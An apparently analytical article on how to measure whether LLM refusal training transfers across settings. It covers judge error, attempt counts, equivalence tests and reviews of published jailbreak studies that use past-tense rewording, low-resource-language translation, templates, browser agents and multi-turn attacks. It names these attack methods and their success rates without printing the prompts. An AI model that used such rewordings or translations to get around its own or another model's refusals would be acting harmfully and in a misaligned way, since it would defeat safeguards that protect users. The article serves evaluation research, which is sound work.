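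Very low rates are the hardest to establish with an imperfect judge. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, and found that having to estimate the judge's error rates greatly reduces the test's power. For example, if the limit is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, it would flag 5.85% of responses from a model at the limit and 5% from a perfectly safe one. Even a 50% chance of confirming that the safe model is below the limit would require more than 1,700 responses labeled as failed attacks, however many responses the judge scores. Reading 299 responses and finding no successful attacks would establish the same limit without a judge.

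Human labels contain errors too. In the study of tense and language, agreement between two safety experts labeling the same responses reached a Cohen's κ of only 0.69. Annotators also need to use the test's definition of success. Those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions would not work, so their labels would be a poor basis for correcting a judge meant to count only useful help.

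## What would show that refusal training transferred to a new setting?

An attack success rate of 30% on rephrased requests doesn't show how much of a model's refusal training carried over from ordinary chat, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The training may have cut the rate from 80% or had no effect, and the 30% could come from one attempt per request or from 20.

### Four claims and the count each one needs

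Arguments about transfer often mix up four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model sometimes fails in the new setting | One confirmed success |
| A persistent attacker will succeed | ASR@*k*, where *k* is a realistic number of attempts |
| The model handles ordinary requests safely | ASR@1 on requests like those that users send |
| Refusal training has an effect in the new setting | Matched rates with and without the training |

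The easiest claim to prove is that failures exist, because one successful attack is enough if a person confirms that it is genuine. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often serves as an "existence proof" in this way. For example, Anthropic reports that the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Opus 5 and completed one of the cybersecurity tasks, using prompts written for that task. This proves that the safeguards have a gap, but it doesn't show how often attackers would get through.

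Failed attacks are weaker evidence. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and completed none, but a different attacker might still succeed.

One failure in a new setting doesn't show that refusal training transferred badly, since the same model probably fails occasionally in ordinary chat too. Claims about persistent attackers and ordinary users need only the failure rate in the new setting. A claim about the effect of training also needs results from the same model without that training.

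### One attempt or many?

The main reason to count many attempts is that attackers can retry cheaply, and one useful answer may be all they need.

Making many attempts at each request can also reveal a difference that single attempts would miss. Suppose every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success in chat and a 1% chance in another language. With one attempt at each of 100 requests, a tester would expect about zero successes in chat and one in the other language, which is too few to tell the settings apart. With 100 attempts at each request, at least one attempt would succeed for about 10% of requests in chat and 63% in the other language.

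The case for single attempts is partly that each retry risks detection. If each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the attacker blocked, the chance of success within *k* attempts is

$$p\,\frac{1-[(1-p)(1-d)]^k}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and nothing blocks the attacker, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If the attacker has a 10% risk of being blocked after each failure, that chance falls to 33%.

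Many users are also not attackers. Someone who asks a harmful question, perhaps out of curiosity or distress, may accept the first answer, and ASR@1 describes that situation much better than ASR@100.

The right number of attempts to test, *k*, depends on the threat. A person running an open-weight model at home can try thousands of times unobserved, while a company can suspend a customer after a few suspicious requests.

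### Unequal numbers of attempts

Suppose every request has a 5% chance of success per attempt, both in chat and after rephrasing. A tester who tries each chat request once and each rephrased request 20 times will measure success rates of about 5% and 64%. The 59-point gap comes from the extra attempts, not from weaker refusals.

This mistake is easy to make because tests of new settings often try several versions of each request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested models in up to 60 languages and placed some requests inside ten different jailbreak templates. Trying several templates uncovered more failures than trying one. They point out that this increase reflects the extra attempts and doesn't mean each attempt was more effective.

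A comparison with unequal numbers of attempts can still support a conclusion if the extra attempts work against it. In the Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR after one attempt (3.1%) was higher than Claude Opus 5's after 15 (2.0%). Giving Sol's attacker another 14 attempts could only widen the gap. Similarly, if a model's ASR is clearly lower after 20 attempts in a new setting than after one attempt in chat, its refusals are not weaker there.

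### Ceilings

The size of the gap between the two settings depends on *k*, even when both use the same *k*. In the next table, each attempt has a 5% chance of success in chat and a 20% chance after rephrasing.

| Attempts | Chat | Rephrased | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 67.2% | 44.6 |
| 9 | 37.0% | 86.6% | 49.6 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 98.8% | 34.7 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 0.6 |

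The gap grows to about 50 points, then almost disappears as both rates approach 100%. A study with 100 attempts could report that rephrasing makes no difference, even though it makes each attempt four times as likely to succeed.

These figures assume that all requests in a setting are equally hard to refuse. If 5% of chat requests and 20% of rephrased ones always succeeded, and the rest never did, the gap would be 15 points at every *k*. A wide gap at 20 attempts therefore doesn't mean that transfer is worse than a 15-point gap at one attempt would suggest. A plot of ASR against *k* shows where ASR levels off.

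### The worst version and the typical one

A tester who tries ten rewordings of each request can report the average success rate, the rate for the best single rewording, or the share of requests for which at least one rewording succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the last two and warn that both generally rise as the tester adds more options. The three figures can differ widely. For the encoding attack, they were 16%, 81% and 100%.

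Only the average success rate across rewordings describes a typical rewording. If each of ten rewordings has an independent 5% chance of success on each request, counting a request as broken when any of them succeeds gives a rate of about 40%. Reporting only the best rewording also overstates the typical rate, though by less. With 100 requests, the highest of the ten observed rates would average about 8.6%, even though every rewording has a true rate of 5%.

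Attack success rates can differ between languages by much more than chance would produce. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The model's attack success rate was about 35% in Latvian, while the median across the languages was about 3%.

The Latvian result matters to anyone with Latvian users and to an attacker who can choose the language, but it is misleading as evidence that refusals generally fail outside English. The mean rate of about 10% isn't typical of the languages either, because seven had rates below 4% and the other five had rates above 12%.

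### A baseline without refusal training

Let *U* be a model's ASR without refusal training and *R* its ASR with it. The share of the effect that carried over is

$$\text{share carried over} = \frac{U_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}}}{U_{\text{chat}}-R_{\text{chat}}}.$$

Suppose training cuts the ASR from 80% to 2% in chat and from 80% to 30% in a new setting. The rate falls by 78 points in chat and 50 in the new setting, so about 64% of the effect carries over.

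The trained model's rates of 2% and 30% alone don't show how much of the training's effect transferred. If the untrained model had complied with only 30% of requests in the new setting, the training would have had no effect there. If the untrained model had complied with all of them, about 90% of the effect would have carried over.

The result is imprecise because the calculation combines four rates. If each rate is measured on 100 independent requests, the 95% interval around 64% runs from about 47% to 81%.

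Allowing many attempts can hide the effect of training. With 20 attempts and equally hard requests, the untrained model's ASR would be practically 100% in both settings. Training would lower it to 33% in chat, but only to 99.9% in the new setting. A persistent attacker would nearly always succeed in the new setting, even though training cut the chance of success per attempt there from 80% to 30%.

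Krasnodębska and colleagues provide data for a real calculation. They started with modified versions of Llama 3.1. Other developers had removed these models' refusals by deleting the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless instructions. Krasnodębska and colleagues then trained the models to refuse again, in one case using only English examples. The table shows results in three languages for the 70-billion-parameter model.

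| Language | ASR, refusal removed | ASR, after English training | Fall (points) | Share of the English fall | Fall relative to starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.05% | 81.1 | 100% | 99.9% |
| German | 49.8% | 1.4% | 48.4 | 60% | 97% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 53.5 | 66% | 73% |

When starting rates differ as much as they do here, the relative fall in compliance is a better measure of transfer than the formula. The formula shows slightly more transfer to Slovenian than to German, even though the retrained model complied with 19.8% of Slovenian requests and only 1.4% of German ones. The German rate started at 49.8%, so it could not have fallen by 81 points.

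A suitable baseline can be hard to find. A model with its refusals removed may keep other traces of its original safety training, which could help the new training transfer to other languages. A base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, may not answer coherently. Neuwinger and colleagues measured an ASR of 3.1% across 44 languages for the base version of Apertus-8B, compared with 10.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. The lower rate doesn't mean that the base model was safer, because in at least one language they could score fewer than 30 of its responses.

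Some developers have a better baseline. Anthropic, for example, has a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 with reduced harmlessness training, which it used to measure how well the model could run a political influence campaign. Those results are scores out of 32, so they can't serve as a baseline ASR, but Anthropic could get one by running the same version on the harmful requests used in chat and agent tests.

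The cleanest design is to train two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy's data contains no refusals. Repeating the training several times would show how much the result varies between runs.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show transfer

Suppose a model complies with 5 of 100 requests in chat and 5 of 100 in a new setting. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If the true ASR were 5% in chat and 12% in the new setting, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about 43% of the time.

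A significance test can provide evidence that two rates differ, but a non-significant result is not evidence that they are the same. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, Halsey (2025) says that about half of scientific papers make this mistake.

Equivalence testing checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The tester first chooses a margin δ, below which differences are small enough to ignore. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a true difference of δ or more. If the data rule it out in both directions, the tester can call the rates equivalent at that margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the method for psychologists and bases the margin on the smallest effect of interest.

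You can do the same check with a confidence interval: both tests succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. In the example with five successes in each setting, the 90% interval extends a little over 5 points either way, so it establishes equivalence with a margin of 6 points but not 3.

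Halsey uses two imaginary studies of deer to show how little a non-significant p-value reveals. The ordinary test for a difference in heart rate gives a p-value of 0.245 in both, but only one study's data rule out any difference larger than the margin of 10 beats per minute. In the other study, the researcher needs more data.

Showing that two rates are close takes many requests. If both true rates equal *p*, the number needed per setting for 80% power is about

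$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

Often the tester only wants to show that the new setting is not worse than chat by more than δ. A non-inferiority test does this with fewer requests, because the sample-size calculation uses 0.84 instead of 1.28. The table assumes true rates of 5%.

| Margin (points) | Requests per setting, equivalence | Requests per setting, non-inferiority |
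|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 325 | about 235 |
| 3 | about 900 | about 650 |
| 2 | about 2,000 | about 1,500 |
| 1 | about 8,100 | about 5,900 |

The required sample size rises further if the new setting really is slightly worse. With true attack success rates of 5% and 6%, a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin needs about 1,600 requests per setting. Pairing the results by request can reduce the required sample size.

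### Choosing the margin

A tester who sees the results first can always choose a margin that the data satisfy. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore recommends setting the margin in advance and basing it on something concrete, such as a practical requirement or a known level of noise.

In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) used equivalence testing with ASRs. They found that one way of speeding up language models, running fewer of their internal subnetworks, could weaken refusals. They called a change in ASR equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lay within ±3 points. This margin is just above 2.75 points, the largest change they saw when they reran the original models with the prompts in a different order.

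Without a fix, the speedup raised one model's attack success rate (ASR) by 18.4 percentage points on 472 requests under a jailbreak. With the fix, the changes for three models ranged from −2.1 to +1.3 points. On 889 new requests, ASR still rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points with the fix, and two of the three models passed a non-inferiority test. A small observed increase is not enough to pass, because the confidence interval must also exclude increases larger than the test's margin.

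A margin that suits one ASR can be far too loose for another. If the chat rate is 5%, a 3-point margin allows up to 8% in the new setting. If the chat rate is 0.5%, the same margin allows up to 3.5%, seven times the chat rate.

*NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, uses an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models in its equivalence analysis passed, although paired tests found a significant difference for four of them. Those differences were at most 4.8 points, which the researchers considered too small to matter. For harmful requests, a 10-point margin would usually be too wide.

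When nobody agrees on a margin, a tester can report the smallest one that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of what models can report about their own computation. For a difference between two ASRs, that margin is

$$\delta_{\min} = |\hat{d}| + 1.645\,\text{SE},$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the observed difference. With five successes per 100 requests in both settings, it is about 5 points. Readers can then decide whether a difference that large would matter to them.

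Equivalence is easy to show when both rates are near a ceiling, but it is then almost no evidence of transfer. In the ceiling example, with enough requests, the chat and rephrased rates after 100 attempts would pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin, even though the per-attempt rates differ fourfold.

Testing whether the trained model's rates are equivalent can only show that the model is about equally safe in both settings. To show that training had an equal effect, the equivalence test has to compare the fall from the untrained baseline in each setting. If the ASR falls from 80% to 5% in both settings, and each of the four rates is based on 100 requests, the difference between the two falls has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points.

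### Differences, ratios and odds

Which of two models' training appears to transfer better can depend on whether the change in ASR is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If model A's ASR rises from 1% in chat to 3% in a new setting, while model B's rises from 10% to 20%, A has the smaller increase in percentage points (2 versus 10) but the larger relative increase (it triples, while B's doubles).

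| Measure of the change | Model A | Model B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in ASR | 2 points | 10 points | A |
| Ratio of ASRs | 3.0 | 2.0 | B |
| Ratio of the odds of success | 3.06 | 2.25 | B |
| Relative fall in refusals | 2% | 11% | A |

Refusals here are all responses that don't count as successful attacks. The two relative measures differ because one compares the small share of requests that succeed and the other compares the large share that fail. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, because counting refusals instead of successes gives its reciprocal, which represents the same size of change.

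The same problem arises in other fields. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which one group's outcome rises from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. Both rise by 5, but the first doubles while the second grows by a third. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one always depends on the other on the absolute scale, the relative scale or both. So if both the model and the setting affect ASR, the models' changes will always differ on at least one of these scales.

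The best scale depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release a product may care most about the difference, because it gives the number of extra harmful responses per 100 harmful requests. A researcher studying how much a new setting weakens refusal may prefer a ratio, but ratios are very unstable at low rates. With 100 requests per setting, model A's threefold increase would be a change from one success to three. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all the rates, so that readers can check the results on other scales.

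Differences and ratios also change with the number of attempts. One scale avoids this when all requests in a setting are equally hard, because then

$$\log(1-\text{ASR@}k) = k\log(1-p).$$

The ratio of these logarithms for success probabilities of 5% and 20% is 4.35 at every *k*. In practice, the ratio will change somewhat with *k* because requests vary in difficulty, and it can't be estimated once every request has succeeded.

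### Other differences between the settings

Tests in two settings may use different requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues had language models write harmful requests separately in each language, matching them by type of crime and style of attack. Even with refusal removed, the 70-billion-parameter model's ASR was 50% in German and 89% in Polish. Milder German requests, differences in the model's ability, or differences in the judge's errors could each explain some of that gap. Translating one list of requests would remove the first explanation if the translations kept the original meaning.

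Weaker ability can look like successful transfer, because a model that doesn't understand a request can't give much harmful help, whether or not it has learned to refuse. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, measures how often the model understands the prompt. It warns that a lower ASR than in English may reflect better safety or poor comprehension.

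Suppose a model understands all 100 requests in English and complies with 10. In another language, it understands only 40 and complies with 8 of them. The overall ASR falls from 10% to 8%, but the ASR among understood requests doubles from 10% to 20%. This comparison is imperfect because the 40 requests may be simpler or more direct than the others. Even so, the lower overall ASR is poor evidence that refusal training transferred.

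A model can also refuse everything in an unfamiliar format without recognizing any harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies encoded prompts, argues that tests need harmless requests in the same encoding to detect this. If the model refuses those too, training may have made it cautious about the format, but it hasn't taught the model to recognize harmful requests there. The paper also lists flaws in its own testing method. Six of them made models look safer, while only one made attacks look more successful than they were. One of the six was a judge that counted a reply as a refusal when the model had only repeated the prompt.

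Outsiders also rarely know what a model's training covered. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Opus 5 as a proprietary mix. If that data included refusals in agent tasks, a low ASR in those tasks would show that direct training works, not that refusal training transferred. Anthropic says the 129 environments in its browser test never appear in training, so the model can't have memorized them, but it may still have trained on other browser attacks.

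A model may also have been trained on the test itself. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer who adds a benchmark to the training data between two versions of a system. The benchmark then no longer gives a valid comparison of the versions, even though the testing procedure hasn't changed.

Researchers who do the training themselves have more control. Neuwinger and colleagues kept 16 of their 60 test languages out of their safety training data. They also removed every reply that opened with a refusal from the general instruction data they mixed in, so that refusals would come mainly from the data they were studying. But an instruction-tuned model may already have seen refusals in some of those 16 languages during earlier training, so keeping a language out of the added training doesn't guarantee that it is new to the model.

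## How do published transfer claims hold up?

The best-known claims about transfer compare a low attack success rate in ordinary chat with a much higher rate in another setting. Weaker refusals may explain part of the gap, but the higher rate often also comes from more attempts, a different system prompt or a different scoring method. Matching the conditions shrinks many published gaps, but some large ones remain. Several of the papers date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates describe models that developers have since replaced.

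### Requests in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. According to the abstract, GPT-4o's ASR rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense ones. For the 88% figure, a request counted as a success if any of 20 attempts worked, each with a new rewording. The rate on the first attempt was 57%.

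| Requests to GPT-4o | Successes out of 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Past tense, one attempt | 57 | 47% to 66% |
| Past tense, 20 attempts | 88 | 80% to 93% |
| Future tense, 20 attempts | 61 | 51% to 70% |

One past-tense attempt accounts for 56 of the 87 percentage points in the headline comparison, with an interval of about 46 to 66. The other 31 points come from the next 19 attempts. Retrying the direct requests could not have closed the gap. If each direct attempt had a 1% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed on at most about 18% of the requests. Even at 5.4%, the top of the interval for the direct success rate, they would succeed on at most 67%.

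The future-tense attacks used the same rewriting model, number of attempts and judge as the past-tense attacks, so comparing the two tests whether the tense itself matters. The past tense had the higher success rate in all ten models tested, by 27 points (about 15 to 39) on GPT-4o and by 48 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53% against 5%). Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat questions about the past as harmless history.

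The size of the effect depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4, the attack success rate after 20 attempts fell from 88% to 65% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Answers to historical questions are hard to grade because a general account of how people once did something may be of little use to an attacker.

To say how much of the refusal training's effect carried over, we would also need GPT-4o's rates without that training. If the model would otherwise answer every request in either tense, the training cut the single-attempt rate by 99 points for direct requests and by 43 points for past-tense ones, so about 43% of its effect carried over. Using the 20-attempt rate for the past tense instead gives only 12%. On this assumption, the training generalized partly, although it offers little protection against someone who keeps trying.

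### Adding past-tense examples to the training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether direct training would close the gap. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tested it on the other 50 requests, with 20 attempts at each.

| Refusals in the added training data | ASR, past tense | Borderline harmless requests refused |
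|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 50 test requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1%. The fall is still far too large to be chance. The test requests were new, so the model had learned to refuse past-tense requests on subjects missing from the added data. But this is evidence that training directly on past-tense requests works, not that training in one tense transfers to another.

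At the 5% setting, the model also wrongly refused about seven times as many borderline requests as before. The 2% setting looks like a better compromise, although its ASR could be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Testing the model on harmless questions about history would show whether it had learned to recognize harm or had just become more likely to refuse questions in the past tense.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* finds that refusal training generalizes poorly to unfamiliar attacks, but that models become significantly safer with best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the best. It concludes that the models have enough safety knowledge, but that the training does not consistently lead them to use it.

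This improvement comes from repeated attempts, which here help the defender. A model that refuses an attack 40% of the time will produce at least one refusal in eight independent responses 98% of the time. The improvement shows that the model can refuse these attacks, but it doesn't require much hidden knowledge, since even a modest chance of refusing each time would produce it.

Rewording still matters for some newer models. In Buskila's experiment with MedGemma-4B, presenting a question as a legitimate task raised the attack success rate, with the original and reworded questions run the same number of times.

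### Low-resource languages

A language is low-resource if little text in it is available for training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages and sent the translations to GPT-4 with greedy decoding. Human annotators labeled each response as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear.

The abstract reports a success rate of 79%, compared with less than 1% in English. The 79% is a combined rate, which counts a request as a success if it worked in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The rate for each language alone was much lower.

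| Language | ASR | 95% Wilson interval | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.2% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 49% to 57% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 39% to 47% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.8% | 25% to 33% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 13% to 19% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Any of the four | 79.0% | 75% to 82% | | |

The average success rate across the four languages is 35%. If success in each language had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%, so the four translations worked almost like four separate attempts. Yong and colleagues present the combined rate as a measure of an attacker who can choose the language for each request. It suits that purpose, but it doesn't measure the success rate for someone who writes only in Zulu.

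With one attempt in each language, the ASR was still 52 points higher in Zulu than in English (about 48 to 56), so the gap doesn't depend on combining languages. Most of the other languages didn't show such a large gap. Among the eight with more training text, the ASR ranged from 0.6% in Italian to 13.3% in Bengali.

Three attacks succeeded in Italian and five in English, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to +0.5 points. GPT-4's attack success rates in the two languages would therefore pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. This shows that GPT-4 is similarly safe in both languages, but not that safety training transferred to Italian, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Italian the refusal training included.

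The unclear responses complicate the ranking of the low-resource languages. GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the Hmong requests, far fewer than in Zulu, but two thirds of its Hmong responses were unclear. Some were nonsense, and others only identified the language or translated the request. Among the responses that annotators could classify, the attack succeeded 86% of the time in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani. GPT-4 was therefore least likely to refuse in Hmong, but its poor command of the language lowered the ASR. A later model with better Hmong could have a much higher ASR even if it were just as likely to refuse.

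### Multilingual results since 2025

Large gaps between languages persist in newer open-weight models. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tests three of them on 572 translated requests in each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of requests (about 80% to 86%) and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. The judge model, WildGuard, classified English translations of the responses. Judges can mistake a poor or literal translation for compliance, so human labels for some of the Yoruba responses would make these rates more convincing.

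*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports how further safety training changed attack success rates in individual languages. The table shows Qwen3-8B before and after supervised fine-tuning, one of the standard methods the paper uses for comparison. The percentages are consistent with 315 requests per language on the MultiJail test and 500 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Language | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after | PKU-SafeRLHF, before | PKU-SafeRLHF, after |
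|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14.0% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| Thai | 9.5% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Bengali | 22.2% | 8.9% | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Javanese | 19.7% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| Swahili | 94.9% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The results for Bengali and Javanese depend on which list of requests is used. On MultiJail, the training cut the Bengali rate by 13 points (about 8 to 19) and raised the Javanese rate by 16 points (about 9 to 23). On PKU-SafeRLHF, neither rate changed significantly. Someone who used only one of these tests could conclude that the training transfers to Bengali or that it doesn't, depending on the test.

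The Swahili rate also stayed near 95% on MultiJail under two other training methods. Either Qwen3-8B hardly ever refuses in Swahili, or the judge labels almost every Swahili response as harmful. This outlier distorts the average across the eight languages with separate MultiJail results, which before training is 25% with Swahili and 15% without it.

Experiments that control the training provide better evidence of transfer than tests of finished models. When Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 70B on refusal examples in English only, compliance also fell sharply in German and Slovenian, although it remained much higher in Slovenian than in English.

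### Agent tasks and their chat versions

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks, expanded into 440 variants, for agents with simulated tools such as email and web search. On the public test set, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% and Mistral Large 2 1.1%. The researchers wrote that such compliance may imply that safety training doesn't fully transfer to agents.

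The agent results alone can't establish whether refusals transfer from chat to agent tasks. Mistral Large 2 may also refuse very little in chat, which would leave few refusals to transfer. For four models, an appendix adds the comparison with chat, using similar requests that the model could answer without tools.

| Model | Refused as an agent | Refused in chat | Difference (points), 95% interval |
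|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 22.7 (3 to 43) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 6.8 (−8 to 22) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 6.8 (−6 to 19) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 6.8 (−4 to 18) |

The paper reports 76 tasks for this comparison, but its percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 44, so the intervals here assume 44. All four models refused more requests in chat than as agents, but only GPT-4o's difference is significant on its own. The three Claude models each refused three more requests in chat, and their differences wouldn't be significant with 76 tasks either.

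With a jailbreak template, the differences were larger but less consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 29.5% of requests as an agent and 72.7% in chat, while Claude 3 Haiku refused 90.9% as an agent and 72.7% in chat. The researchers had tuned the template mainly on one agent task, which may have made it less effective in chat.

The wording of the system prompt mattered at least as much as the setting. The default prompt told the agents to call all necessary tools, fulfill the request and ask no follow-up questions. Adding a two-sentence instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusals from 48.9% to 82.6%, an increase of 34 points, compared with the 23-point gap between agent tasks and chat. The 264 public tasks are probably four versions each of 66 original tasks. If we count each original task once, the interval for the increase is about 19 to 49 points.

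AgentHarm's main measure is a harm score rather than an attack success rate. The score gives partial credit for each step that the agent completes, so it also reflects ability. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet each refused about 76% of tasks, but their harm scores were 7.4% and 20.7%. On tasks they didn't refuse, Gemini scored 29% and Claude 80%. Refusal rates are therefore better for studying refusal training, and harm scores are better for judging how much damage an agent might do.

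### Browser agents

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) matches chat and agent requests more closely. It uses 100 harmful requests, each in two forms, one for a chatbot and one for an agent that operates a web browser. The browser version kept the meaning but added what the agent needed to act, such as an email address. GPT-4o's ASR was 12% as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent, a difference of 62 points (about 51 to 73).

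However, the browser agent had more chances to comply than the chatbot. The chatbot gave one response, while the agent could take up to ten steps. In some logs, an agent refused at several steps and then acted anyway. If an agent had an independent 12% chance of complying at each of ten steps, it would comply at least once in 72% of runs, almost exactly the rate Kumar and colleagues observed.

That match doesn't prove that extra steps caused the increase. If GPT-4o always complied with the same 12 requests and always refused the other 88, ten steps would leave the rate at 12%. Steps in one run also aren't independent, since the agent sees its earlier actions. Reporting how often the agent refused at its first step would help separate the effect of weaker refusals from the effect of extra chances to comply.

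The 74% is still the relevant figure for deciding whether to release the agent, because every user's task involves several steps. But it is a poor measure of how much weaker each refusal has become.

Kumar and colleagues checked two other explanations. Giving the chatbot access to dummy tools did not make it much less safe. Adding a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request made only Gemini 1.5 much less safe. They suspect that developers had not trained the models to refuse in agent settings, which combine long inputs with tool use.

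Scoring also differed between the two settings. A judge model scored the chatbot's answers, but for 53 of the browser requests the harm was in the agent's actions. For 43 of these, the judge model scored a log of the actions, and for the other ten, software counted events such as login attempts. Kumar and colleagues found errors in both directions when they checked the judge by hand, but considered them too few to change the main findings.

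The paper's title fits some models better than others. Without any attack, the GPT-4o agent complied with 74% of the browser requests and the GPT-4 Turbo agent with 67%. The other six agents complied with 10% to 25%.

The study's highest rate is 100%, the share of browser requests for which a direct request or at least one of four attacks worked on GPT-4o. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists this figure after the 12% for chat and the 74% for direct browser requests. The comparison between 12% and 74% is reasonably well matched, but the one between 12% and 100% compares one direct request in chat with up to five attempts on an agent. The 98% for human rewriting includes the 74 requests that had worked directly. Rewriting succeeded on 24 of the 26 that GPT-4o had refused.

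Newer results vary widely between models. In the matched experiment by Gupta and colleagues, some models complied more often with tools than in chat and others less often. The newest commercial models refuse more agent requests than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 refused more of Anthropic's malicious computer-use tasks than Opus 4.8 did. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took fewer harmful actions than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult agent requests based on real usage. Refusal training on agent tasks could explain these improvements without any transfer from chat.

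### Conversations with several turns

A multi-turn attack works toward a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look harmless. It also gives the attacker several chances to get a harmful response, so its ASR may be higher than a single-message attack's even if the conversation doesn't weaken the model's refusals.

Suppose an attacker holds three conversations of five turns each and receives 15 responses. If a single direct request has a 5% chance of success, sending it 15 times would succeed at least once 54% of the time, so the multi-turn attack should have to beat 54% rather than 5%.

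*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. When each attack had the same limits on turns, retries, responses and strategies, the ranking changed substantially, and some methods lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also altered the measured success rates a great deal, because judges used different thresholds for separating partial progress from success.

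One finding from Zhang and colleagues fits the view that retrying explains much of the success. Repeatedly sampling from a single fixed strategy could rival methods that devise many, provided the attacker had a good prompt writer and a good rule for when to retry or start again. But they compared multi-turn attacks only with one another. To measure how much a conversation adds, a tester would have to give a single-message attack the same number of responses. With 159 requests, a rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

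*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) presented identical content either in one message or across several. Protection in one format did not guarantee protection in the other, so a model's refusals can fail in a single message and hold in a conversation, or the reverse.

However, some changes in both directions would occur by chance because, as Larsen found, a model can answer the same request differently each time. Running each format several times would show how many of the changes come from the format.

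### Deliberative alignment

The best-known positive claim is in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which announced a new way of training the company's o-series reasoning models. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a model the text of the relevant safety rules and collects responses whose reasoning refers to them.
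3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself.
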